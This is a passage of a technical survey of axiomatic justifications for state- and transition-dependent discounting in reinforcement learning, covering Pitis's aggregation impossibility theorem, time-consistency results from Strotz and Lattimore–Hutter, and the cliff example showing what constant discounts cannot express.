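| | Pitis | Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Bowling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences rank lotteries over | prospects | finite trajectories in a Markov environment | finite histories, with no environment specified |
| Added conditions | Markov preference, irrelevance of unrealizable actions, dynamic consistency, horizon continuity | memorylessness | Temporal γ-Indifference |
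| Discount depends on | state and action | state, action and next state | observation and action |
| Range of the discount | any positive number, with long-run discounting | any positive number | 0 to 1, both included |
| Infinite time | part of every prospect, controlled by horizon continuity | limit of finite utilities, assumed to exist | policies compared at all sufficiently long finite horizons |

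### Does naming γ in an axiom explain it?

Temporal γ-Indifference already assumes the discount that appears in the theorem's conclusion. If M is the empty history, one line of algebra turns the indifference into u(t·L) = r(t) + γ(t)u(L), so the axiom on its own restates the recursion in terms of lotteries. This is useful for testing whether someone has a given discount, but it gives no reason to have one.

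By Theorem 6.1, Temporal γ-Indifference is equivalent to memorylessness, given the four classic axioms and provided that γ(t) may be any non-negative number. Memorylessness means that the past never reverses an agent's ranking of futures. This condition is defined without a discount factor, yet any agent that meets it must satisfy Temporal γ-Indifference for some γ. Memorylessness therefore explains why a discount exists, while the agent's preferences determine its value.

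The equivalence fails when γ(t) = 0, a case the published proof excludes by assuming γ(t) > 0. With a discount of 0, the agent is indifferent among all futures after t, but memorylessness requires it to keep whatever preferences it had among them. Bowling and colleagues' main theorem allows discounts from 0 to 1 inclusive, while memorylessness excludes 0 and allows discounts above 1. The upper limit is a stipulation that the lottery argument does not require.

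An indifference axiom can also leave the multiplier unspecified. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) considers preferences over distributions of returns when the return uses a fixed γ. Its axiom requires only that discounting by γ shrinks differences in utility by some multiplier α, which need not equal γ. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the utility of a return is its square, then α = 0.9² = 0.81.

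### What the computer-checked proof settles

In December 2026, Bowling and colleagues posted a revision of their paper that reports a formalization of Theorem 4.1 in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The revision also fills a gap. In the 2023 conference version, the proof that rewards and discounts imply Temporal γ-Indifference covered only single histories, although the axiom concerns lotteries. A new lemma shows that the recursion carries over. If P is a lottery that yields history h with probability P(h), then

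u(t·P) = Σ P(h)(r(t) + γ(t)u(h)) = r(t) + γ(t)u(P).

The formalization proves that Theorem 4.1 follows from its premises as written in Lean. It covers only that theorem, so it doesn't verify the equivalence with memorylessness. It also doesn't show whether a person's goals satisfy the axioms, or whether a preference ranking captures everything we mean by a goal, because those questions concern the premises.

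### Comparing different starting points

The axioms require preferences over lotteries whose outcomes each pair a state with a policy, even when the states differ. A robot in a maze never chooses between pairs with different states, because it can only choose among policies from the cell it is in.

Pitis defends these comparisons with a "veil of ignorance", an idea from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, in which someone chooses without knowing which position they will occupy. The agent's designer is in a partly similar situation, because they can set the agent's internal state, including its beliefs about the past, but may be unsure which settings correspond to which histories. Pitis concedes that the designer does not control the external state and that anyone's preferences over prospects are hard to observe.

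An agent's choices within each state can't determine the discount for a single step unless the states share a common utility scale. Suppose an agent walks between two rooms, with a discount of 0.9 in each direction. If we double every utility in the first room and leave the second room alone, the agent ranks its options within each room as before. But the discount in the recursion becomes 1.8 for leaving the first room and 0.45 for returning. Only the product for the round trip, 0.81, is unchanged.

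The trajectory-based systems also need a common scale. They get one by allowing lotteries over trajectories with different starting points, with no account of who would face such a choice. I find Pitis's veil persuasive as a description of a designer's judgment, but less persuasive as a claim about preferences that the agent's own choices reveal.

### Objections to the shared axioms

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, accept Theorem 4.1 but ask whether its axioms always suit the goals people want to express. They mainly question completeness, which requires a preference or indifference between any two options. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice can't be compared, and it is unclear what common measure would apply to a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They also object that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals,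 as in Allais's paradox. They recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals.

These objections apply equally to all three systems because they concern the classic axioms. Bowling and colleagues grant that indifference is not the same as having no preference, and point to alternative axioms that drop completeness. They reply to the complaint that people behave irrationally by saying that stating a goal is different from acting to achieve it.

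They also offer a weaker condition for those who doubt independence. Under this condition, the ranking of two continuations of a history doesn't change when that history goes from being possible to being certain. Independence implies the weaker condition, which they think is much harder to reject, but their theorem still needs independence in full.

Bowling and colleagues only partly address risk. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, and values a policy at its average total reward minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward guarantees a total of 1, so it is worth 1, but the agent has to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute this need for memory to Temporal γ-Indifference and remove it by adding the first reward to the state.

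This recovers the best behavior in the example, but the preferences still violate independence. A guaranteed 2 is better than a guaranteed 1. If we mix each with an equal chance of 0, the lottery between 2 and 0 is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and the lottery between 1 and 0 is worth 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the order reverses.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also accepts the theorem under its own assumptions. It argues that evolution involves a different kind of goal-directed behavior, in which an organism regulates its temperature or acidity to survive long enough to replicate.

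### Varying discounts and randomized choice

Many reinforcement learning agents choose actions at random, with better actions more likely. They usually follow the Boltzmann or softmax policy, which chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in state s and a larger β favors better actions more strongly. Entropy-regularized methods also add a bonus to the value of each state. The bonus is 1/β times the entropy of the choice, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions. This bonus conflicts with the independence axiom, under which a randomized choice is worth exactly the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

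In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (July 2026), Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. He applies the classic axioms and dynamic consistency only to base prospects, in which the policy is deterministic and all randomness comes from the environment. Together, these assumptions yield a reward R(s, a) and a discount γ(s, a), as in his earlier theorem. He states dynamic consistency for single deterministic plans, but the derivation also requires it for lotteries over plans because, as the bakery example showed, a ranking of guaranteed futures alone does not determine the multiplier.

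Pitis then assumes that the same rewards and discounts apply when the agent will choose at random in the next state, and adds two axioms about such choices:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, and an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
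- Monotonicity: better actions are more likely, and improving an action never makes the choice as a whole less valuable.

With at least three actions and all discounts below some bound less than 1, an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it follows a Boltzmann policy for some β > 0 and its values satisfy

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a)), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) E[V(s′)].

For example, suppose β = 1 and a state offers three actions, each worth 10. The state is then worth 10 + log 3, or about 11.1. An action with reward 1 and discount 0.5 that leads there is worth about 6.55, compared with 6 without the log 3 term. So the discount reduces the value of having later choices by the same factor as it reduces the value of later rewards.

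Discounts above 1 can leave the equation for V with no finite solution, because a Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability, even one that the best policy avoids. Pitis considers a single state with a safe action (reward 10, discount 0.5) and a risky one (reward −25, discount 2). The best policy always chooses the safe action and is worth 20. But if β is below about 0.38, the risky action is likely enough that the equation has no finite solution. Horizon continuity excludes this example, since always taking the risky action would double the weight of the future at every step. Under that axiom and a technical condition on the values that policies can produce, the equation has a unique solution for every β when there are finitely many states.

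The case for the Boltzmann rule depends on the two axioms about choice. Pitis acknowledges that much of the result depends on the condition on removing actions, which is a strong assumption, and that the axioms don't explain why being able to choose is valuable. Independence of irrelevant alternatives also works badly when options are near-duplicates. If a language model has eleven equally good responses and ten of them are paraphrases of one another, the rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%.

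## Why does a varying discount not make an agent change its mind?

The theorems above assume consistency over time and derive discounts that vary. Varying discounts are best known, however, as an explanation of why people abandon their plans. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) credits the economist Robert Strotz with showing that "time-variant discount rates imply dynamically inconsistent preferences". The two results are compatible because Strotz's discount depends on how far away a reward is from the present, while the discount in the theorems depends on the transition.

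### A discount on delay

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use this example to introduce the problem. A common explanation is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d days away the weight 1/(1 + κd) for some constant κ. With κ = 0.2, the two offers have these values:

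| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of $110 one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 91.7 |

This person plans to wait for the $110 but changes her mind when fewer than five days remain. When the extra day is a month away, it multiplies the value of a reward by 7/7.2, or about 0.97. When the extra day starts today, the factor is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Waiting is worthwhile only if the factor is above 100/110, or about 0.91.

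Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which discounts on delay avoid such reversals. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide her consumption between 1957 and 1958 will keep to the plan if the relative importance of the two years is the same when 1957 arrives. In 1956 those years are one and two years away, and in 1957 they are zero and one year away. Each extra year of delay must therefore reduce a reward's weight by the same factor, so the weight of a reward d years away must be kᵈ for some constant k, which is ordinary discounting at a constant rate.

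Strotz describes two ways for an agent to deal with a conflict between its present plan and its later preferences. It can remove the later choice, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast, or it can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. To illustrate the second, suppose an agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and choose again at the next step. At that step it can take 3 immediately, or take 1 and receive 3 a step later. If its present weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, the three plans are worth 8, 5 and 9, so it prefers the last. But if its weights at the next step will be 3 and 1, it will then prefer the immediate 3, by 9 to 6. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 now, because the only other plan it would follow is worth 5.

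Strotz distinguished between weighting an outcome by its delay and weighting it by its calendar date. In his example, he might give extra weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because the day is near or because it is his birthday. Only a weight based on nearness changes as the date approaches, and Strotz called the dependence on delay "crucial" to his argument.

### A discount on the transition

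Now suppose each day's wait is a transition with its own discount. Let M be the product of the discounts for the first 30 days, and m the discount for the day after. At the start, the $100 is worth 100M and the $110 is worth 110Mm. On day 30, they are worth 100 and 110m. Since M is positive, the agent ranks them the same way both times, and it waits for the $110 if m is above 100/110.

This works even with the hyperbolic weights from the table. We can write 1/(1 + 0.2d) as a product of daily factors, 1/1.2 × 1.2/1.4 × 1.4/1.6 and so on, of which the first three are about 0.83, 0.86 and 0.88. If we attach each factor to its own day, the wait from day 30 to day 31 has the factor 7/7.2 both at the start and when day 30 arrives. On day 30 the $110 is worth about 106.9, so the agent waits as planned.

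On the first day, this agent weighs every reward as the hyperbolic discounter does. They differ later because the hyperbolic discounter restarts the list of discount factors each day. Past discounts also cancel when they depend on states and actions, because all the futures available to the agent share the same past.

### Discounts that depend on the date

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, give the exact condition for consistency when weights depend only on time. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent may use a completely new list of weights at each step. Its plans remain optimal in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant α(k) > 0 such that

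d(k, t) = α(k) d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

For the agent never to change its mind, each later list of weights must be a positive multiple of what remains of the first list. This is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no ranking. To see why it is necessary, suppose that a reward at time 6 counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward at time 5 when judged at time 1, but only 0.7 times as much when judged at time 5. If the agent can have either 0.8 at time 5 or 1 at time 6, it plans at time 1 to wait, since 0.9 is more than 0.8. At time 5 it takes the 0.8 instead, since 0.7 is less than 0.8. Whenever the two ratios differ, we can produce a reversal by setting the earlier reward between them and the later reward at 1.

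Positive discounts on dated transitions always meet this condition. The weight at time k on a reward at time t is the product of the discount factors between k and t, which equals d(1, t)/d(1, k), so α(k) = 1/d(1, k). If the state includes a clock, these discounts are a special case of state-dependent discounts.

In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, a reward at time t has weight t⁻ᵝ, with β > 1. For β = 2, the discount factor is 0.25 from time 1 to time 2 and about 0.83 from time 10 to time 11. The agent becomes more patient with age but never revises a plan. A fixed lifetime, with weight 1 up to a fixed date and 0 afterwards, is also consistent.

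A horizon that moves with the agent is inconsistent. Suppose an agent counts only the present reward and the next one. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the one after for 3/4, and so on, with no reward until it stops. At every step it prefers to stop at the next one, so it never stops and its total reward is zero. This example is extreme, and Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small differences between successive lists of discounts, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses as measured by the first list.

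A discount that varies by date can make an agent reverse its preference, depending on how the agent applies it. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that applies one discount factor to its whole future at each step, but changes that factor over time. The table compares two agents choosing between a reward of 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. The first is of this kind and uses a factor of 0.95 at step 0 and 0.75 from step 1 on. The second always applies 0.95 to the first transition and 0.75 to each later one.

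| | 100 at step 3 | 110 at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Current factor for the whole future, judged at step 0 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| Current factor for the whole future, judged at step 1 | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| One factor per transition, judged at step 0 | 53.4 | 44.1 |
| One factor per transition, judged at step 1 | 56.3 | 46.4 |

The agent that replaces its factor plans to wait for the 110 but then takes the 100. The other agent chooses the 100 from the start, because at step 0 it already applies 0.75 to the later transitions.

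Gan and colleagues treat the inconsistent agent as a different player at each step, and look for a policy that no player would want to change at its own step. Deciding whether such a policy can begin with a given action takes exponential time in the worst case, while computing an optimal policy under a constant discount takes polynomial time.

### Two objectives with different discounts

Consistency can fail again when an agent combines objectives, even if each objective has a constant discount. In his 2023 paper on aggregation, Pitis describes an agent that either works or plays each day. A day of play earns 0.5 toward the play objective, which has a discount of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 toward the work objective, which has a discount of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two returns.

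| Plan | Work return | Play return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Work forever | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Play once, then work forever | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 2.43 | 0.75 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

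The original plan weights a reward after n steps by 0.9ⁿ if it comes from work and by 0.5ⁿ if it comes from play. To follow that plan on the second day, the agent would have to weight work by 0.9 and play by 0.5, but it starts afresh and weights both by 1.

The total can't have the form r + γ(t)u on the original states. If it did, putting a day of play in front of two futures would multiply the difference between them by the same positive number for every pair of futures. Working forever beats playing forever by 2, and with a day of play in front of each, the difference is 3.2 − 1 = 2.2, so the multiplier is 1.1. Playing once and then working beats working forever by 0.2, but with a day of play in front of each, the difference is 3.18 − 3.2 = −0.02, so the multiplier is −0.1. The day of play has reversed the ranking, which violates memorylessness.

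A similar problem arises when an agent averages two people's valuations of the same rewards. Suppose a robot serves Alice, whose discount is 0.9, and Bob, whose discount is 0.5, and gives their valuations equal weight. Rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps away then have weights of 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. Each further step multiplies the weight by a larger factor (0.7, then 0.76, then 0.81), as in hyperbolic discounting. If the robot recalculates this average from the present at every step, Strotz's result implies that it will sometimes abandon its plans.

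### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that no better rule for combining such objectives can avoid the problem while ignoring the past. He assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and he adds conditions on how they are related:

- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference.
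- Technical conditions: the rule must work for any set of individual preferences, and each of them must be able to affect the result.

No combined preference over prospects satisfies all of these if there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

The proof uses a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Given the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Pareto indifference implies that the combined utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. For two objectives,

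U = c + w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

Dynamic consistency also gives each objective and the combined preference a recursion of its own, with discounts γ₁, γ₂ and γ for a given action. Take two plans for what follows that action, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between their values under the two objectives. We can calculate the difference in combined utility before the action by discounting each objective separately or by discounting the weighted sum, so

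w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

If two plans have equal value under the first objective but not under the second, then Δ₁ = 0 and the equation requires γ = γ₂. If another pair has equal value only under the second objective, then Δ₂ = 0 and the equation requires γ = γ₁. Both can hold only if γ₁ = γ₂, but the axioms allow objectives with different discounts.

Lotteries provide the pairs we need. In the work-and-play example, compare the plan to play once and then work with two lotteries:

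| | Work return | Play return |
|---|---|---|
| Play once, then work forever | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 90% work forever, 10% play forever | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 50% work forever, 50% play forever | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first lottery differs from the plan only in play, by 0.4. One more step reduces this difference to 0.2, so the combined discount would have to be 0.5. The second lottery differs from the plan only in work, by 1.2. One more step reduces this difference to 1.08, so the combined discount would have to be 0.9.

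Letting the discount vary by transition doesn't help, because Pitis already lets all three discounts depend on the state and action, and the argument applies to each state and action separately. We could choose one factor for days of work and another for days of play, but each would still multiply the combined value of everything afterwards. Here the same day needs a factor of 0.9 for later work and 0.5 for later play. If the objectives share a discount function, their weighted sum has that function too, even if the discount varies widely between transitions.

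The example shows that one pair of different discounts is enough for a contradiction, even if the rule isn't required to work for every set of preferences. Pitis suggests that an "objective" time preference, if one exists, would resolve the conflict by giving every objective the same discount, but this would override what Alice or Bob wants. He instead gives up the assumption that the combined preference is independent of the past.

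### Adding the past to the state

The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount after every step. If h is the history so far, and the agent then takes action a in state s, the new weight of objective i is

wᵢ(h, s, a) = wᵢ(h) γᵢ(s, a).

After the first day, work has a weight of 0.9 and play has a weight of 0.5. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.68. The agent therefore goes to work, as it planned.

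The rewards now depend on the past, so they are no longer Markov on the original states. Adding the past to the state makes them Markov again, but recording the last H steps in full could require on the order of (|S| + |A|)ᴴ states, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Pitis needs only one extra number per objective, the product of the ratios γᵢ/γ so far, where γᵢ is the objective's own discount and γ is the combined discount. If both individual discounts are constant, the relative weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so adding the step count to the state is enough. Even then, the work-and-play problem grows from a single state to a new state every day.

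The theorem behind this remedy determines only the ratio between the weights, not the combined discount. Pitis mentions setting that discount to the highest individual discount or rescaling the weights to add up to 1, but considers the choice an open normative question.

Staying consistent also has a drawback when an agent's preferences change. Work gains on play by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each day, so after ten days its relative weight is about 357 times what it was. Following the first day's preferences thus commits the agent to working forever. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, where each update gives a share η to the accumulated weights and 1 − η to the current generation's own weights. He tests it in a version of the example where, over ten steps, the agent comes to value play only once every ten days. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever,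 which is worth 3.2 under the first day's preferences. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. The later preferences gain influence with only a small loss under the first day's preferences, but the agent is no longer fully consistent.

### Deriving the memory from the preferences

Pitis adds a specific kind of memory to solve one problem. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, starts from preferences that may depend on the entire past and derives the memory they require. He treats two histories as equivalent if they end in the same physical state, each plan from there is as good after one as after the other, and adding any further step to both leaves them equivalent.

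If the diner who likes variety cares only about her last meal, all histories that end at the same time of day with fish as the last meal become one state. If how tired she is of fish depends on how often she has eaten it this week, the state must include that count. Haskell proves that this is the smallest memory that lets the given utilities be evaluated recursively, since any other such memory must distinguish at least the same histories.

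For a history h, present consumption c and a plan f for later periods, the recursion is

U(h, (c, f)) = W(h, c, M(h, V)),

where V lists the utilities that f would give in each possible next state. M reduces this list to a single number, and W combines that number with present consumption. In the discounted case, M is an average and W is a reward plus a discount times the average. Haskell allows many other functions, provided that neither ever falls when future utility rises. The recursion can therefore represent habits, beliefs that change with experience and aversion to uncertain probabilities. Under further conditions, the memory splits into one part for beliefs and another for tastes.

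These preferences can change with experience without making the agent abandon its plans. Haskell's version of dynamic consistency requires that if one continuation is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it is also at least as good in advance. The comparison in each next state uses the preferences the agent will have there, so the plan already takes the change into account. If the available options also depend only on the reduced state, and some continuity conditions hold, ordinary dynamic programming on that state finds a policy as good as any that uses the full history.

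The theory covers only finite horizons, and the reduced state may be as large as the full history. It also requires comparisons between different pasts, such as the same plan after a traumatic history and after a happy one, even though no one ever gets to choose between them. Because Haskell doesn't assume the independence axiom, the utility scale is no longer unique up to a positive affine transformation. How strongly W responds to future utility depends on the scale we choose, so the preferences don't determine a unique discount function.

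## What can a constant discount not express, and how close can it come?

Consistency over time doesn't require a constant discount. Pitis uses a walk along a cliff to show what can go wrong when we impose one.

### The Cliff Example

An agent walks along the side of a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, low, middle and high. At each step the agent can stay on its path or step down one level, but it can't climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities to seven possible walks:

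| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| From the high path, step down twice in a row, then stay low | 70 |
| From the middle path, step down at once, then stay low | 80 |
| From the high path, stay one step, then step down twice | 60 |
| From the middle path, stay one step, then step down | 70 |

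Nothing about these numbers looks irrational. Now suppose we try to reproduce them with one state per path and γ = 0.9. The reward for a walk's first transition must then be the value of the whole walk minus 0.9 times the value of the rest:

- staying low: 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10
- stepping from middle to low: 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10
- stepping from high to middle: 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2
- staying in the middle: 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2
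- staying high: 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3

These five rewards determine the values of the two remaining walks. Staying in the middle forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and staying high forever is worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30. The correct utilities are 0 and 50, so the rewards rank the two walks in the wrong order.

No other constant discount helps. For a general γ, the reward is 70 − 80γ for staying in the middle and 60 − 70γ for staying high. The first is larger by 10 − 10γ, and dividing by 1 − γ gives the difference in value between the two endless walks. That difference is 10 in favor of the middle path whenever 0 ≤ γ < 1, but it should be 50 in favor of the high path.

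The reversal also affects a choice the agent can face. From the high path, it can either stay there or step down to the middle and stay there. At γ = 0.9, stepping down is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, which is better than the −30 for staying on the high path.

### Rewards and discounts that fit

In a supplement, Pitis gives a reward and a discount for each transition that reproduce the utilities:

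| Transition | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |
| Middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| High to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |

The calculations below give all seven utilities correctly. Walking forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50 on the high path. Stepping down from the middle path is worth −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80, and stepping down twice from the high path is worth −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70. Staying one step first gives 0 + 0.875 × 80 = 70 from the middle path and 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 from the high path.

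The preferences also satisfy horizon continuity. If the agent delays its descent from the high path by 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, the walk is worth 70, 60, 55 and 52.5. These values approach 50, the value of staying on the high path forever. From the middle path, the same delays give 80, 70, 61.25 and about 53.6, which approach 0. The preferences in the cliff example therefore satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms. Every model with a constant discount below 1 also satisfies them, so the axioms allow strictly more preferences than constant discounting does.

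Pitis notes that other rewards and discounts also fit. For the step from middle to low, for example, any reward r and discount m with r + 100m = 80 works, because only one walk can follow. But the discounts for staying high and staying in the middle are fixed. Each is the fraction of a difference in utility that remains after the transition, which is (60 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 0.5 for staying high and (70 − 0)/(80 − 0) = 0.875 for staying in the middle. Because both transitions end where they began, rescaling the utilities separately for each starting state would not make these discounts equal.

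### The optimizing MDP

A constant discount can still produce the right behavior from an agent that plans perfectly. Let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and let U*(s′) be the best utility available from the next state s′. Choose any constant γ from 0 up to but not including 1 and define the reward as

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)].

Pitis calls the result the optimizing Markov decision process (MDP). His Theorem 6 states that it has the same optimal policy and optimal values as the original preferences. This follows from the definition of R. If the future from s′ is worth U*(s′), then taking a in s is worth R(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)], which by that definition equals U*(s, a). Every action therefore has its correct utility, provided that the agent acts optimally afterwards, so the optimal policy is unchanged.

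The rewards we calculated for γ = 0.9 are those of the optimizing MDP for the cliff. With γ = 0, the rewards would be the utilities U*(s, a), and an agent that cared only about its next reward would correctly walk down the cliff, because that reward would already account for the future. But calculating these rewards requires first finding the best plan under the true discounts.

It takes even less to reproduce a single policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other action is enough. They regard preferences as a more precise specification of a goal, because preferences also compare any two behaviors that fall short of the best. The optimizing MDP does better than their +1 and −1, since it assigns the correct utility to one mistake followed by perfect behavior. Further mistakes cause errors, as these walks from the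 high path show:

| Walk from the high path | True utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Step down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Stay one step, then step down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay two steps, then step down twice | 55 | 51 |
| Stay three steps, then step down twice | 52.5 | 42.9 |
| Stay forever | 50 | −30 |
| Step down once, then stay in the middle forever | −2 | −20 |

### How large the error is

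When there are finitely many states, Pitis's Theorem 7 shows that a policy's true utility is exactly its value in the optimizing MDP minus a correction. The correction is a sum over all future steps of the discount error times the expected shortfall at the next state, with each product weighted by the true discounts along the way. The discount error is the true discount minus γ, and the shortfall is how far the policy's value at a state lies below the optimal value there, both measured in the optimizing MDP.

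If the agent stays on the high path forever, the discount error is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and the shortfall is 70 − (−30) = 100. The sum is −40/(1 − 0.5) = −80, so the true utility is −30 + 80 = 50. If the agent stays on the middle path forever, the discount error is 0.875 − 0.9 = −0.025 and the shortfall is 80 − (−20) = 100. The sum is −2.5/(1 − 0.875) = −20, so the true utility is −20 + 20 = 0.

In the optimizing MDP, both policies lose exactly 100 compared with acting optimally from the same path. The true losses are 20 for staying high and 80 for staying in the middle.

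An optimal policy has no shortfall, so its error is zero. Because the error is a linear function of the shortfall, Pitis takes the formula as some support for the natural hypothesis that an agent tends to be better off when it performs better in the optimizing MDP. But he stresses that a smaller shortfall doesn't guarantee a higher utility. The optimizing MDP would never overestimate a policy if no true discount exceeded γ, but γ is below 1 and his axioms allow single discounts above 1, as in his version of the cliff where the agent may stumble. On the original cliff, none of the discounts in the supplement exceeds 0.9, so the optimizing MDP's values are never too high, but the ranking is still wrong.

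### Imperfect agents

None of this matters to an agent that always finds the optimal policy. Pitis doubts that we can rely on such agents, because the only general-purpose agents he knows of are humans, whose limits are well documented. He thinks general-purpose preferences may be too complex for any intelligent agent to satisfy optimally.

Suppose the walker hesitates on the middle path, stepping down with probability only 0.1 at each step. The true utility u of being on the middle path then satisfies u = 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 0.875u, which gives about 37.6. Stepping down from the high path is worth −2 + 0.9 × 37.6, or about 31.9, so this walker should stay high, which is worth 50. In the optimizing MDP at γ = 0.9, the same calculation gives about 27.4 for stepping down and −30 for staying high. A walker who uses those rewards therefore steps down and gets a true utility of about 31.9 instead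 of 50.

Something similar happens when the environment changes, for example if a rockfall closes the low path. The true rewards and discounts still apply to the remaining transitions, and they give a value of 50 for staying high and −2 for stepping down to the middle. The rewards of the optimizing MDP are out of date because they were calculated from a best plan that is no longer possible. They favor stepping down, with a value of −20 compared with −30 for staying high.

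A designer who knew exactly how an agent errs could calculate the rewards from the agent's actual values instead of the optimal ones. For example, the construction works for the Boltzmann agents in Pitis's later paper if we replace U* with values that account for the agent's random choices. The new rewards would suit that agent, but not one that makes different mistakes.

### Rewards inferred from behavior and rankings

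Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer rewards from behavior. By Theorem 6, any constant discount below 1 can explain optimal behavior that satisfies the axioms, so perfect demonstrations can't reveal that the true discount varies. Real demonstrations are imperfect, however, and Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that the usual methods assume the person is approximately optimal, which is a serious limitation when the person is still learning. A learner often has to choose among suboptimal plans, which a constant discount can misjudge.

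People may also look only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) proves that no constant discount gives rewards the same weights as this kind of planning, even after rescaling. Someone who plans three steps ahead gives the fourth reward a weight of zero, but powers of a positive discount never reach zero. A model with a constant discount could represent this person only as impatient.

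Other methods ask people to compare trajectories. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which fits a reward model to the comparisons so that a policy that maximizes it, under a given horizon or discount, is likely to select the best trajectories. If the comparisons come from someone with the cliff preferences, the fitted model must misrepresent some of those preferences, but not necessarily the same ones that the optimizing MDP misrepresents.

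For example, take γ = 0.85 and rewards of 15 for staying low, −5 for middle to low, 0 for staying in the middle, 2 for high to middle and 7.5 for staying high. This model correctly values the three endless walks at 100, 0 and 50, and the immediate descents at 80 and 70. It now misvalues the delayed descents. Staying high for one step and then stepping down twice gets 67 instead of 60. Stepping down at once, waiting one step in the middle and then stepping down again gets 59.8, while the supplement's rewards and discounts give 61. The model therefore ranks these two walks in the wrong order.

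Changing the rewards moves the errors, and a good fit may keep them away from the comparisons that matter most. But we can't remove them all, because a model with these three states that ranked every lottery correctly would need a multiplier of 0.5 for staying high and 0.875 for staying in the middle.

### Ending at random instead of discounting

Two other substitutes reproduce the utilities exactly, but one needs a different environment and the other needs more states. The first replaces discounting with a chance of stopping. After each transition t, the process continues with probability γ(t). Otherwise it moves to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. With no discount at all, the expected total is

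r(t) + γ(t)u(τ) + (1 − γ(t)) × 0,

which equals the discounted utility.

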